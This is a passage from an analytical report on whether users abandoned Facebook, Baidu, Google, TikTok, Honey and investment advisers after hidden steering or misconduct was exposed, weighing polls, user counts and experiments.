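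These figures almost certainly overstate the reaction among users in general. The respondents were Guardian readers who chose to answer a poll about the scandal, and angry readers had more reason to answer. If only half of the readers who saw the poll had lost trust, but they were about five times as likely to answer as the others, the result would still be 84%. If a third had lost trust, they would need to be about ten times as likely to answer. Everyone who answered had also heard the news, and people who consider closing an account may not close it. aytm's *Facebook Experiments Survey* (2014), an October market-research poll that was not limited to one newspaper's readers, also found that most users thought the experiments invasive. The disapproval was therefore real, but 85% of the survey's respondents had a Facebook account.

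Facebook averaged 802 million daily users worldwide in March 2014 (Facebook, 2014) and 829 million in June, according to its next quarterly results. Most of the anger came at the very end of June or later, so the June figure is in effect the last one from before the exposure. The count rose to 864 million by September (Fortune, 2014) and 936 million by the following March (Facebook, 2015). The number of daily users grew by 27 million in the quarter before the exposure and by 35 million in the quarter after it.

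These counts rule out a mass departure. If the Guardian poll had represented all users, and one in ten of those considering closing their accounts had done so, Facebook would have lost about 55 million people. To end up 35 million ahead, it would have had to gain 90 million others in the same three months, more than three times its growth in the previous quarter. The counts don't rule out a loss of a few million, which would be smaller than the normal variation between quarters. They are also worldwide, while the press coverage was heaviest in English, and they don't show whether people who stayed visited less often.

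### Cambridge Analytica

The 2018 exposure was chiefly about data misuse. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* recounts that the researcher Aleksandr Kogan built a personality quiz on Facebook in cooperation with Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people took the quiz and gave it access to their profiles. It also collected data on their friends, bringing the total to 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica used the answers and "likes" to build personality profiles for political advertising. Facebook found out in late 2015 and banned the app, but didn't tell the users affected. The Guardian and The New York Times reported the story in March 2018 with the help of a whistleblower.

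Cambridge Analytica was also accused of hidden steering, since the advertisements allegedly used people's personalities to influence their votes without their knowledge. But Brown (2020), in *Should I Stay or Should I Leave?*, notes that none of the news reports suggested Facebook was complicit. Users learned that Facebook had guarded their data badly and kept quiet about it. That is a good reason to doubt its integrity and to share less with it, but it has little bearing on whether the feed is worth reading. A user who tightened their privacy settings and kept scrolling may have responded sensibly.

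Consumer Reports (2019) ran nationally representative US surveys in May 2018 and January 2019 and concluded that trust in Facebook had clearly declined since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In the January survey, 63% of account holders said Facebook should not be allowed to collect data about them when they were not on the site.

Unlike most polls, the study of breach victims followed the same people over time. The researchers recruited 380 American Facebook users through a website where people do small tasks for pay. They surveyed them twice in April 2018, just before Facebook began telling users whether the quiz had taken their data and again two weeks after. The quiz had taken data from 104 of them. Relative to the other users, these victims' trust fell by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, and their intention to keep using Facebook fell by 0.24. Only 183 people answered again in November,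 when the researchers found no consistent difference between victims and others.

That result doesn't show that trust fully recovered. The first survey took place three weeks after the story broke, when average trust was 3.6 out of 7, and these people had not been surveyed before the scandal. By November the victims' trust was roughly back to its level in early April, but that level may have been well below its level before the scandal. The third survey also included just 52 victims, so it could have missed a small lasting difference. Trust and reliance differed in the first survey, where respondents' intention to stay averaged 4.75, above the middle of the scale, while their trust was below it.

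### Did people use Facebook less after 2018?

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from late April 2018, reported by Firstpost, about half of American Facebook users said they hadn't recently changed how much they used the site, a quarter said they were using it more, and a quarter said they were using it less or had left. Reuters concluded that the last two groups roughly balanced out. They were similar in size, but the poll grouped people who had deleted their accounts with people who had skipped a few days. Among all adults, 64% used Facebook daily, compared with 68% in a similar poll a month earlier. Each figure had a margin of error of three points, so there may have been a small drop or none.

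A year later, there was still no sign that people were leaving Facebook in large numbers. Pew Research Center's *Social media usage in U.S. remains unchanged despite a year of turmoil* (2019) found that the share of American adults who used Facebook was statistically the same as in early 2018. Facebook (2018) counted 1.45 billion daily users worldwide in March 2018, 13% more than a year before, and its count for March 2019 was 1.56 billion, up another 8%. Growth had slowed, but it had been slowing since at least 2014, when it was 19%, as one would expect of a service with fewer people left to sign up.

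One survey of about 1,500 people did suggest a large loss. Edison Research used it to estimate that Facebook had lost around 15 million American users since 2017, according to Social Media Today's *Are you using Facebook as much as you used to?*. That period began before the scandal. The same article gives another firm's estimate that Facebook lost 2.8 million users under 25 in 2017 and 2.1 million in 2018. If that is right, young people were leaving faster in the year before the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

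Other evidence suggests that people stayed on Facebook but used it less. Pew Research Center surveyed users in May and June 2018 and found that, in the past year, 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more, 26% had deleted the app from their phone, and 54% had adjusted their privacy settings. These figures don't show how much the scandal changed behavior, although news reports often linked the two. Many people take breaks from Facebook in an ordinary year, and the question covered twelve months, about nine of them before the story broke. Pew's results also included no earlier survey with the same question for comparison.

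In 2019 the Guardian reported data from the analytics company Mixpanel showing that likes, shares and posts on Facebook had fallen by almost 20% since April 2018. This figure seems to be the clearest sign of a behavioural backlash. Digital Marketing Magazine adds that activity rose over the summer and fell again in autumn and winter, whereas a simple reaction to the March news would have caused the steepest fall in spring, perhaps followed by a recovery. Later scandals that year may account for some of the second fall. Fortune (2019) lists two, over Russian disinformation and over Facebook's attempts to discredit its critics, so it is hard to say which exposure users were reacting to by then.

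It is also unclear whether Mixpanel's figures reflect overall Facebook use. The Week's *Why are so many Britons leaving Facebook?* explains that Mixpanel counted how many people opened web pages or services in Facebook's built-in browser. Someone who spends all evening reading posts and watching videos may never do that.

Facebook had also changed its feed. In January 2018, two months before the reports, Mark Zuckerberg announced that it would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and media, and he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. DIGIT mentions a deliberate choice by Zuckerberg that year as a possible cause of the fall Mixpanel measured. It also reports an estimate that Americans spent three minutes less a day on Facebook in 2018 than in 2017. The change could have reduced clicks on outside links even without the scandal. A fall in likes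 and comments would be less expected, because the stated purpose of the change was to encourage interaction between friends. Engagement had already been falling for years, though. The Conversation cites research that found posts, comments, likes and shares by users fell by almost a third between 2015 and 2016.

To separate these causes, researchers would need a comparable group of users who had never heard of Cambridge Analytica, or a comparable network that the scandal didn't touch. Neither was really available. The evidence fits a modest fall in activity that the scandal contributed to, and fits almost as well a fall that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't fit the mass deletion of accounts that people using the hashtag #DeleteFacebook called for.

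### Why people stayed

Brown interviewed ten students aged 18 to 29 after the scandal. All were concerned about privacy, but none left Facebook permanently because of Cambridge Analytica. Several had stopped using it for a while or cut back, partly over privacy and partly for other social reasons. Many saw giving up personal data as a condition of using social media. The sample is too small to show how common these responses were. Hinds, Williams and Joinson interviewed 30 people at a British university about privacy after the scandal. Their paper's title, *It wouldn't happen to me*, refers to another reason for staying, the belief that targeted advertising works on other people.

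Facebook was hard to leave mainly because users' contacts were there. Casey Fiesler, who had helped analyse the comments on the emotion experiment, spoke to the University of Colorado Boulder about a later data-sharing scandal. She expected no more of a mass exodus than after Cambridge Analytica, because people had built their social and working lives around the site.

A separate experiment in the study of breach victims tested this kind of dependence. Its 653 participants imagined belonging to a network called SocialNet that had lost their data. Some read that most of their friends used only SocialNet and that they had a lot of content there. Others read that their friends were spread across several networks and that they had shared little. The first group was more willing to stay, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and trusted SocialNet more, by almost half a point, even though both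 groups had read the same breach notice. The first group also reported more inner conflict and discomfort.

The researchers suggest that people who can't easily leave talk themselves into a better opinion of the company. If so, the difficulty of leaving makes users speak better of an advisor as well as keep using it, and a survey would understate how much the exposure had bothered them. Alternatively, people may rate a network more highly because having all their friends on it makes it better. The discomfort counts somewhat against this explanation, since users who were simply happier with SocialNet should have felt less of it.

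## What happened when search engines and recommendation feeds were found to favour hidden interests?

Baidu and Google kept most of their users after regulators found hidden interests in their rankings, even though trying another search engine takes a few seconds and, unlike leaving Facebook, doesn't mean leaving friends behind. Chinese users had few good alternatives, while habit and inattention probably kept many European users from trying the ones they had. People who discovered that a feed or a hotel rating was skewed often kept using it too, though some began to use it differently.

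### Baidu and the death of Wei Zexi

In 2014, doctors told Wei Zexi, a student in Xi'an, that he had a rare and advanced cancer. His family looked for treatments on Baidu, China's largest search engine, which led them to a Beijing hospital belonging to the armed police. *Whom to Trust When Sick?* (Li, 2016) recounts that a doctor there promised a very high chance of saving him with immunotherapy and falsely claimed to be working with Stanford University. The treatment failed and left the family deep in debt. Wei blamed Baidu in an online post in February 2016 and died that April, aged 21. By 7 May, 370 million people had read about the case on the social network Weibo.

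The hospital made the false claims, but Baidu had sold it a place in the search results. WGBH (2016) reports that the result was labelled as promoted, though Wei may not have understood this. According to Li, critics found the label unclear and complained that paid entries could fill a whole page. Davis (2016), in *Chinese search giant's model 'misleading'*, notes that Baidu's annual report described customers paying for "priority placement" in its search results. But patients don't read annual reports, so disclosing an aim there still leaves it hidden from users.

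Davis reports that China's internet regulator found that Baidu relied too heavily on price to rank paid results and didn't mark them clearly, which made it easy to mislead users. Baidu promised to give paid results eye-catching labels, limit them to 30% of each page, and set up a fund of 1 billion yuan (about $154 million) to compensate future victims. During the investigation, it removed 126 million paid results from 2,518 medical institutions.

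*Baidu CEO Says Loss of User Trust Could End Company* (Pressman, 2016) quotes an email to staff in which Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, warned that the company "could go out of business in just 30 days" if it lost its users. He also wrote that senior engineers often compromised users' experience for commercial interests.

Baidu's users didn't leave. According to Baidu (2016), 667 million people used its mobile search in June 2016, 6% more than a year earlier. Business Recorder reports that growth had been 21% in the last quarter of 2015 and 9% in the next quarter. Most of the slowdown therefore came before the outcry, which peaked in early May.

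A better source on users is *2016年中国网民搜索行为调查报告* (2017), a telephone survey of 1,408 people that CNNIC, China's internet statistics agency, conducted at the end of 2016. Respondents reported which search engines they had used in the previous six months, a period entirely after the scandal. Among those who used general search engines on their phones, 97.3% had used Baidu, compared with 97.2% a year earlier. On computers, the figure fell from 97.6% to 96.1%.

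In the same survey, use of Baidu fell only slightly more than use of general search engines as a whole. Among everyone who had searched for anything online, including inside shopping and video apps, the share using Baidu fell from 93.1% to 82.9%, while the share using any general search engine fell from 94.6% to 85.0%. CNNIC attributed the decline to apps increasingly delivering information before people searched for it, and to newer internet users searching less. Distrust of Baidu may have pushed some people towards those apps, but the survey can't distinguish them from people who simply found the apps more convenient.

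Some people may also have moved part of their searching to Sogou, a smaller rival. The share of phone searchers who used it rose from 25.2% to 44.5%. Almost nobody had dropped Baidu, so most of the new Sogou users must have been using both. Someone who moved nine-tenths of their searches to Sogou would still count as a Baidu user in this survey. But a very large shift seems unlikely, because WGBH put Baidu's market share at 70% in 2016, and Caixin Global's *Baidu Accused of Giving Self-Serving Search Results in Viral Post* put it at more than 70% in 2019, when a new complaint arose.

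Trust in search advertising was already too low to fall much. CNNIC found that 11.9% of users trusted it in 2015 and 16.0% at the end of 2016, while the share who distrusted it fell from 66.8% to 64.5%. CNNIC credits the small improvement to tighter regulation, including a rule from August 2016 requiring search engines to label each paid result prominently. The question covered advertising on all search engines, so trust in Baidu itself may have moved differently. But Baidu's conduct was already public knowledge. State television had exposed fraudulent advertising on Baidu years before, and in January 2016 the company was criticised for selling control of a haemophilia forum to an unlicensed hospital. Users who had followed those stories would have learned little about Baidu's motives from Wei's death, however much it angered them.

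Baidu's advertising revenue grew by only 0.8% in 2016, after growing by 32% in 2015. However, the company had dropped many medical advertisers and faced new limits on what it could sell, so revenue could have stalled even if every user had stayed. Profit is an even worse guide to whether users left. Baidu's net income fell by 34% in the second quarter of 2016, but the company was also spending heavily on its delivery and payment businesses.

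Sterling, in *Chinese scrutiny of Baidu ads after bogus cancer treatment causes death*, predicted at the time that Baidu would keep its market share because its competitors were weak. China had blocked Google, and many angry users said they wanted it back. "If Google would come back to China, I would never use Baidu again," wrote one user quoted in What's on Weibo's *Baidu Scandal Brings Business Ethics to the Forefront*. That promise was easy to make because Google wasn't about to return, but it fits the earlier model of switching, in which users' leaving depends on having a better alternative.

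A company also has less reason to keep its promises when its users have no alternative. A year later, Caixin Global's *Misleading Hospital Results Land Baidu Back in Hot Seat* (2017) reported that Baidu had begun to relax its limit of four advertisements a page on some medical searches. In the 2019 complaint, Fang Kecheng, a former journalist, wrote that pages from Baidu's own publishing platform made up more than half of the first page of results for searches such as "Brexit". Baidu replied that the platform supplied less than 10% of all its results. Both figures could be right, because Fang looked only at first pages for a few news topics. Neither shows whether Baidu favoured its own pages deliberately, so the steering is only suspected.

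Baidu has since lost many users, but long after the scandal. *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 中国商报, reports that monthly users of Baidu's main app fell from 708 million in September 2025 to 604 million in September 2026. Some of the fall is probably due to people being able to ask AI assistants instead. Estimates of Baidu's recent market share are too erratic to show a clear trend. The web-traffic firm Statcounter put it at 45% in December 2024 and 64% in November 2025, according to The Egg, and at 49% in 2026, according to Searchlab (2026).

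### Google Shopping

In June 2017 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service, which lets people compare products and prices from many shops. According to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), Google began in 2008 to place its own service's results at or near the top of the page and to apply ranking rules that pushed rival services down, so that even the best-placed rival appeared on page four on average.

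The European Commission found that the ten results on the first page of a Google search receive about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, while the first result on page two receives about 1%. Those figures alone don't show that position matters, since good results tend to be near the top anyway, but moving the same result from first to third place cut its clicks by about half. After Google began favouring its own shopping service, traffic to that service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom, and traffic to at least one rival there suddenly fell by 85%.

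In 2021, on Google's first appeal, the EU's General Court upheld the fine but found no proof that Google had harmed competition in general search, as distinct from shopping comparison. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Google's second and final appeal (*The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024), but noted that a dominant company doesn't necessarily break the law by favouring its own products. Google told Euronews (2024) that changes it made in 2017 had since sent billions of clicks to more than 800 comparison services.

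The favouring is therefore proven, but the courts were judging harm to competition, not whether Google had deceived its users. Users could see the shopping box at the top of the page, but they couldn't see that Google had demoted the alternatives or judge what they were missing.

There is little sign that users left Google. The Commission put Google's share of general search above 90% in most of the countries it covered, and Searchlab, citing Statcounter, reports 88.8% for Europe in October 2026. The two figures may cover different countries, so the small gap between them doesn't establish a decline. Search Engine Journal identifies two turning points in Google's European share, one in November 2018, well over a year after the fine, and one in April 2024, five months before the final judgment.

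The April 2024 change followed the introduction of choice screens, which ask people to pick a browser or search engine instead of accepting the one already installed. Search Engine Journal attributes the shift to these screens. They may well have contributed, but there was probably another cause, because its list of declines also includes 1.3 points in Switzerland, which is outside the EU and its rules.

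Many users may never have heard of the decision. Those who had could scroll past the shopping box and keep using Google for other searches.

The problem persisted while people continued to use Google Search. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found, under a newer law, that Google Search still ranked its own services, now including flights, hotels, translation and sports results, more favourably than similar ones. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports a fine of €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company.

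### Experiments with biased rankings

Neither case shows how far a biased ranking can change what people think, or whether a warning would protect them. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested the first question in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), which reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, stated a preference, spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine, and then stated their preference again. Everyone had access to the same web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw pages that favoured one candidate first, a second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a mixture.

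In the largest American experiment, 2,100 people considered the candidates in Australia's 2010 election, whom few of them knew. After they searched, the number who preferred the candidate favoured by the ranking rose by 37.1%. That percentage is relative to the number who preferred the candidate beforehand, not to the whole group. If 100 people out of 200 preferred a candidate at first, about 137 would afterwards, a net change of 18.5% of the group.

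Fewer than one in ten of these participants noticed that the ranking was biased, and those who noticed shifted towards the favoured candidate at least as much as the others. One explanation is that they took the ranking as evidence. Someone who sees ten pages praising one candidate may recognise the imbalance and still conclude that this candidate is stronger.

Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues tested warnings in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), with 3,600 participants in 39 countries. Without a warning, the number preferring the candidate favoured by the rankings rose by 39.0%, almost the same as before. An alert about the bias reduced the rise to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert to 13.8%. People who saw alerts also spent more time on lower-ranked results. Only a ranking that alternated between the candidates eliminated the effect.

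The alerts were like an exposure that reaches every user at exactly the right moment, yet the more effective one still left about a third of the ranking's effect. People seem to have only partly corrected for the influence, as with the political chatbot whose instructions participants had read beforehand. Full correction is difficult because a reader who knows that a ranking favours one side still doesn't know what the missing pages would have said.

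These experiments probably overstate the power of rankings in a real election. Participants knew little about the candidates, used a single source of information and answered immediately afterwards. The effect was much smaller, at around 10%, when Epstein and Robertson tested voters during India's 2014 election, although these voters were undecided too. A real campaign also exposes voters to weeks of news, conversations and advertising that may counteract the rankings.

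The experiments also don't show that any search engine has favoured a candidate. Google's head of search at the time, Amit Singhal, denied in Politico that the company had ever re-ranked results to manipulate users. His denial proves little by itself, but later research complicates the suspicion. *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (Robertson et al., 2023) compared the results people saw with the sites they visited, and found that people's own choices were more partisan than the results Google showed them. Political steering by Google remains a suspicion, whereas the courts have confirmed that it favoured its shopping service.

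### Why people stay with Google even without a scandal

Users who learn that their advisor favours hidden interests still learn nothing about the alternatives. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues showed how much this could matter in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), a field experiment with American desktop users. The experiment involved no scandal, so it gives some idea of the user inertia that an exposure has to overcome.

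In an experiment, requiring some Google users to make an active choice between search engines raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. Most people still chose Google when the choice took no effort, so the effort of changing a setting explains little of Google's dominance.

The researchers paid other Google users to try Bing for two weeks. Those who accepted thought better of Bing afterwards, and 33% preferred to keep using it after the payments ended. Many of them had apparently underestimated Bing because they hadn't used it. However, they had all agreed to the trial, so the share might be lower among Google users in general. Two weeks is also long enough to form a habit, and some people may have stayed with Bing as much out of habit as for its quality.

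The researchers changed another group's default search engine from Google to Bing. Many never changed it back. The researchers attribute this to persistent inattention, which normally benefits Google.

A user may therefore lose trust in Google but keep using it because they never think about choosing a search engine. A user who does think about it may still stay because they have a low opinion of Bing. News of an EU fine doesn't prompt users to consider switching or improve their opinion of Bing, while a choice screen at least makes them consider the choice.

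Users may not lose much through inertia, though. Allcott and colleagues estimated that correcting people's beliefs and removing the obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points but benefit the average consumer by only about $6 a year. Many users are nearly indifferent between the two search engines, so the gain from switching could easily be too small to justify spending half an hour comparing them after a scandal. The calculation would be different for someone in Wei's position, because a single misleading medical result can do more harm than years of slightly better searches could offset.

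### Learning that a feed or a rating is skewed

A feed is harder to check than a search page, because its users haven't asked a question and don't know what could have appeared. After Facebook's emotion experiment, many commenters had only just learned that an algorithm chose the posts they saw. To study that discovery directly, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues built a tool that showed 40 Facebook users the posts in their feed beside all the posts their friends had made (*Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds*, 2015).

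Of the 40, 25 hadn't known that Facebook filtered the feed. They were surprised and angry, especially when posts from family and close friends were missing. Some had come to the painful conclusion that a friend had chosen to exclude them, when in fact the algorithm had left out the friend's posts.

The anger didn't last. By the end of the session, most participants were satisfied with what the algorithm had selected. When the researchers contacted them again two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with the feed as they had been before learning about the filter. They also said they used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it.

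A survey on the first day would therefore have recorded a backlash that later disappeared. The tool may have helped to calm people because, unlike news reports about a feed, it showed them exactly what they had missed, much of which was probably of little interest. The follow-up relied on participants' reports of their own use and had no comparison group. Facebook's filtering was also an ordinary part of its service, and these users might have been less forgiving if they had learned that advertisers were paying to hide their friends' posts.

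A rating scale can itself skew scores. Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues compared scores for 803 hotels on three websites in *Be careful; things can be worse than they appear* (2017). Booking.com's scores were up to 37% higher than the others', especially for hotels of low to medium quality. Its ratings appeared to be out of 10, but the lowest score a guest could give was 2.5. A hotel halfway between the worst and best possible ratings would therefore score 6.25, when most readers would expect 5.

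The researchers then analysed reviews by 162 users who had discovered the problem themselves, often because the site displayed a higher score than they had meant to give. These users used their reviews as warnings. Some worked out how the scale operated, others gave the score they thought the hotel deserved, and some wrote that they no longer trusted the site. A traveller who knows about the scale can correct for it and keep using the site, much like the user in the earlier model who learns to skip the first result.

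The study can't show how many people stopped using Booking.com, because it included only users who noticed the skew and stayed long enough to write about it. The skew is proven, but it's unclear whether Booking.com intended it. The company earns commission on reservations, so flattering scores for mediocre hotels would serve its interests, but careless design could have produced the same rating scale.

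### TikTok's boosted videos and the claims of suppression

The steering in the first TikTok case was clearly deliberate. In January 2023 Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes, in *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral*, that employees could push chosen videos into users' main feed. TikTok called this "heating" internally, and according to its documents, boosted videos accounted for about 1% to 2% of all daily views. The company had used the tool to attract influencers and brands, and some employees had misused it to promote their own accounts or those of people close to them. The videos carried no label, and many viewers would have assumed that the algorithm had picked them to match their interests.

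TikTok's audience appears to have kept growing after the company acknowledged that it promoted some videos. Two months later, it announced 150 million monthly users in the United States. Pew Research Center found that 33% of American adults used TikTok in mid-2023, up from 21% in 2021. Most of the period between those surveys came before the Forbes report, so a brief dip afterwards is possible, but the increase makes a large, lasting loss of users very unlikely.

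The small scale of the boosting may help explain why. If one or two views in a hundred come from boosted videos, a typical viewer loses very little and can swipe past a dull video in a second. The boosting did more harm to creators, who were competing for attention against videos that TikTok's staff had promoted.

The second case drew a stronger reaction, although the evidence was weaker. On 22 January 2026, a joint venture whose investors included the software company Oracle took control of TikTok's American business. Within days, users complained that videos criticising immigration enforcement were failing to upload or getting no views, and that they couldn't send messages containing Jeffrey Epstein's name. Many concluded that the new owners were suppressing political content. TikTok blamed technical faults after a power cut at a data centre, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced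 an investigation.

A power cut could explain failed uploads and missing view counts on videos about any subject. Deliberate suppression should have affected some subjects more than others, but individual users could see only what happened to their own videos. People who had posted about immigration also had more reason to suspect censorship than people who had posted recipes. The early complaints showed that something had gone wrong, but not that anyone had chosen which videos would fail.

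Many people acted on the suspicion anyway. CNBC, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported that Americans deleted the app almost 150% more often over about five days than in the previous three months. The number of active users was still roughly unchanged from the week before, which is possible because deletions are normally rare. If one user in 1,000 usually deletes the app each day, a 150% increase means 2.5 in 1,000. Over five days, that adds fewer than eight extra deletions per 1,000 users, and some of those people may have reinstalled the app later.

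The alleged suppression also wasn't the only reason for the deletions. TikTok had just asked users to accept a new privacy policy, which alarmed many of them, and some objected to the new owners' political connections. Others may have been tired of an app that wasn't working. But users had a reason to act in 2026 that they had lacked in 2023. They could see their own videos failing and had new owners to blame, whereas the earlier boosting had gone unnoticed in a feed they enjoyed.

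## When do people leave an exposed advisor?

Most users stayed with Facebook, Google and Baidu after an exposure. But Honey, a shopping tool, lost about a third of its users on the Chrome browser. After Bernard Madoff's fraud, many American investors withdrew money even from advisers unconnected to him. In both cases, people had an acceptable alternative. But Madoff's case was far more severe, since he stole his clients' savings, while Honey's critics accuse it of hiding discounts.

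### How Honey earned its money

Honey is a free browser extension that shows a pop-up offering to look for coupon codes when users reach the checkout of a participating online shop. PayPal bought it for about $4 billion in 2020. Much of Honey's publicity came from YouTube, where it sponsored around 5,000 videos on more than 1,000 channels, according to an estimate in *Honey, the popular browser extension promoted by MrBeast* (Smith, 2024).

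Honey earns affiliate commissions, which shops pay to whoever sends them a customer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026) describes how they work. Suppose a YouTuber reviews some headphones and links to a shop below the video. The link contains a code that identifies the YouTuber. When a viewer clicks it, the shop stores the code in the viewer's browser. If the viewer then buys the headphones, the shop reads the code and pays the YouTuber a share of the price, up to 40%. Most shops use last-click attribution, which means they pay the whole commission to whoever's code is most recent.

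In December 2024, the YouTuber MegaLag published a video that accused Honey of replacing other people's commission links. The creators who later sued allege that when a user responded to the pop-up, Honey briefly opened a hidden tab and replaced the referring creator's code with its own, even if it had found no coupons or the user had only closed the pop-up. PPC Land (2025) describes a test in which Honey collected a $35 commission on a purchase and gave the buyer reward points worth 89 cents.

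MegaLag also accused Honey of withholding coupons. Honey promised the best codes, but its partner shops could allegedly decide which ones it showed. Princess Polly, an Australian clothing retailer and Honey partner, had described this control in a company podcast. A shopper who saw a 5% coupon might therefore stop looking even though a 20% coupon was available elsewhere.

Withholding coupons is a clearer case of hidden steering than replacing a creator's link, because replacing the link costs the creator money but doesn't change the buyer's price. It does, however, stop viewers from supporting the creator when they clicked the link to do so. PayPal replied that Honey "follows industry rules and practices, including last-click attribution", which addresses the commissions but not the coupons.

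Creators had therefore advertised a tool that may have been taking their income. Linus Tech Tips, a channel that had promoted Honey in more than 160 videos, noticed the replaced links and ended the partnership before MegaLag's investigation, but didn't publicise the problem. Once the accusations were public, creators had a reason to urge people to remove Honey and could reach the audiences that had installed it on their recommendation.

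### How many users left

Honey had more than 20 million Chrome users before the video. It lost about 3 million almost immediately and then regained about 1 million, according to *Honey has now lost 4 million Chrome users* (Schoon, 2025). The count fell to 16 million by March 2025 and 14 million by July. It was 12 million on 31 December, according to 9to5Google's *Honey has lost 8 million Chrome users in the past year*.

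The decline didn't continue steadily into 2026. ExtScope's *Honey*, a page that tracks the extension, shows 13 million users in early June 2026 and a loss of 1 million over the previous 30 days, so the count must have risen to 14 million before falling again. *Honey lost over 7M Chrome users and 7,000 merchants after MegaLag's investigation* (Drecksler, 2026) relays the latest figure, from August. MegaLag found that Honey had lost over 7 million users since the first video, which would leave about 13 million.

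Chrome's store rounds these counts to whole millions, so a small change can look like a large one. PayPal's *Honey* page there showed exactly 16,000,000 users in March 2025. 9to5Google's *Honey accused of sketchy user data practices as more Chrome users uninstall* gave the count as 13 million on 22 December 2025, and nine days later it reached 12 million. A million people may have left over the holidays, or a few thousand may have taken the count past a rounding boundary. Rounding alone can't explain the rise from 12 to 14 million, which required at least about a million additional users. The sources don't explain where those users came from.

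The counts also combine removals with new installations, so they can fall even if no existing user reacts to the exposure. Suppose a tenth of Honey's 20 million users normally drop out each year, perhaps when they buy a new computer, and newcomers replace them. If creators stop advertising Honey and half as many newcomers arrive, the count falls by a million in a year. The sudden loss of 3 million is therefore better evidence of a backlash than the slow decline that followed.

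Honey's user count also fell on Firefox, which publishes exact figures. PPC Land put it at around 460,000 in July 2025, and Honey's page in the Firefox store showed 279,663 in November 2026, a drop of 39%. But PayPal hadn't updated the Firefox version since 2021, and the page announced that Honey would leave Firefox on 30 December 2026. Some users may have left because the product was neglected.

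A change in Honey's conduct doesn't seem to have brought users back in 2025. By March, a new Google policy prohibited Chrome extensions from taking over affiliate codes without disclosure or without benefiting the user. Schoon found that Honey no longer did what the first video had shown, but its user count fell by another 4 million by the end of the year. The policy dealt with commissions, so it gave users little reassurance about coupons. Many users may also never have heard about the change.

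People who had heard about Honey's exposure soon had a new reason to doubt it. Many affiliate networks, the companies that connect shops with creators, require extensions to stand down when a creator's code is already present. In a later video, MegaLag alleged that Honey used signs such as an account's age and cashback history to judge whether it could safely break this rule. If so, Honey followed the rule mainly when a user looked like a tester. Sobel's argument about credibility applies here, because good conduct under observation is weak evidence of good motives.

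Honey may also have become less useful. Affiverse (2026) reports that in January Rakuten became the first affiliate network to act against it. Two other networks also suspended Honey, though Rakuten later readmitted it. By August Honey had lost around 7,000 partner shops, according to Drecksler, and its stock of coupon codes had fallen from about 90,000 to 50,000. People who removed it in 2026 may have done so because it rarely found them a discount any more.

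Still, about 13 million people kept Honey on Chrome, even though removing it takes two clicks. Many had probably not heard the accusations. Others may have reasoned that some coupons were better than none. If Honey saves someone $20 a year and they would never search for codes themselves, removing it costs them $20 a year, even if an honest version would save them $30. In the earlier formula, a low switching cost makes leaving worthwhile only if the alternative is better.

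### The Honey lawsuits

The courts haven't yet decided whether Honey took commissions that belonged to creators. In November 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the creators' suit because they hadn't shown that their contracts with shops entitled them to the money. The creators then added the contract terms, and in June 2026 the judge allowed the amended case to proceed. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would support a case. The case still hadn't settled in late July, according to *PayPal Honey Affiliate Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025). By August it had reached discovery, in which the creators can demand PayPal's internal communications.

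British users who sued over the promise of the "best" discounts have done worse. *Orrick Secures Dismissal of Class Action Against PayPal Over Subsidiary's Marketing Claims* (Black, 2026) reports that another judge dismissed their case in June without permission to amend it again. The judge found that they had received some benefit from their purchases and hadn't shown a connection between the commissions they wanted back and any loss of their own. They have appealed, according to MediaPost's *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit* (2026). A similar consumer case against PayPal was still under way in June.

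The British users' difficulty would arise in many cases of hidden steering. A shopper rarely knows which coupon Honey left out or how much that coupon would have saved, although a creator can at least compare sales with commissions.

### How the Madoff fraud spread distrust

Madoff's clients could easily identify their loss. He had put their money into his own bank account instead of investing it, and he used the same account to pay clients who wanted to withdraw money. This theft was far more serious than a skewed ranking or a missing coupon. Courts ordered $17 billion in restitution after the fraud came to light in December 2008. The case is useful here because researchers measured its spillover to other advisers.

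December 2008 was also in the middle of a financial crisis, when investors had many other reasons to withdraw money. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) used the victims' addresses to separate the effect of the exposure from that of the crisis. They identified 10,276 names from a court-released list of Madoff's clients, who were concentrated in the Northeast, parts of California and southeast Florida. They compared investment advisers whose clients lived in places with many victims to those whose clients lived in places with few, before and after the exposure.

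Suppose both groups' assets had been growing at the same rate until 2008. If assets then grew by 10% at advisers with few victims nearby and by 4% at advisers with many, the fraud would account for the 6-percentage-point difference. The crisis affected both groups, so the comparison removes its general effect. Gurun and colleagues left out Madoff's firm and every adviser that had allegedly invested with him. The direct victims' losses could explain less than 5% of the remaining withdrawals, so people whom Madoff hadn't robbed must have withdrawn most of the money.

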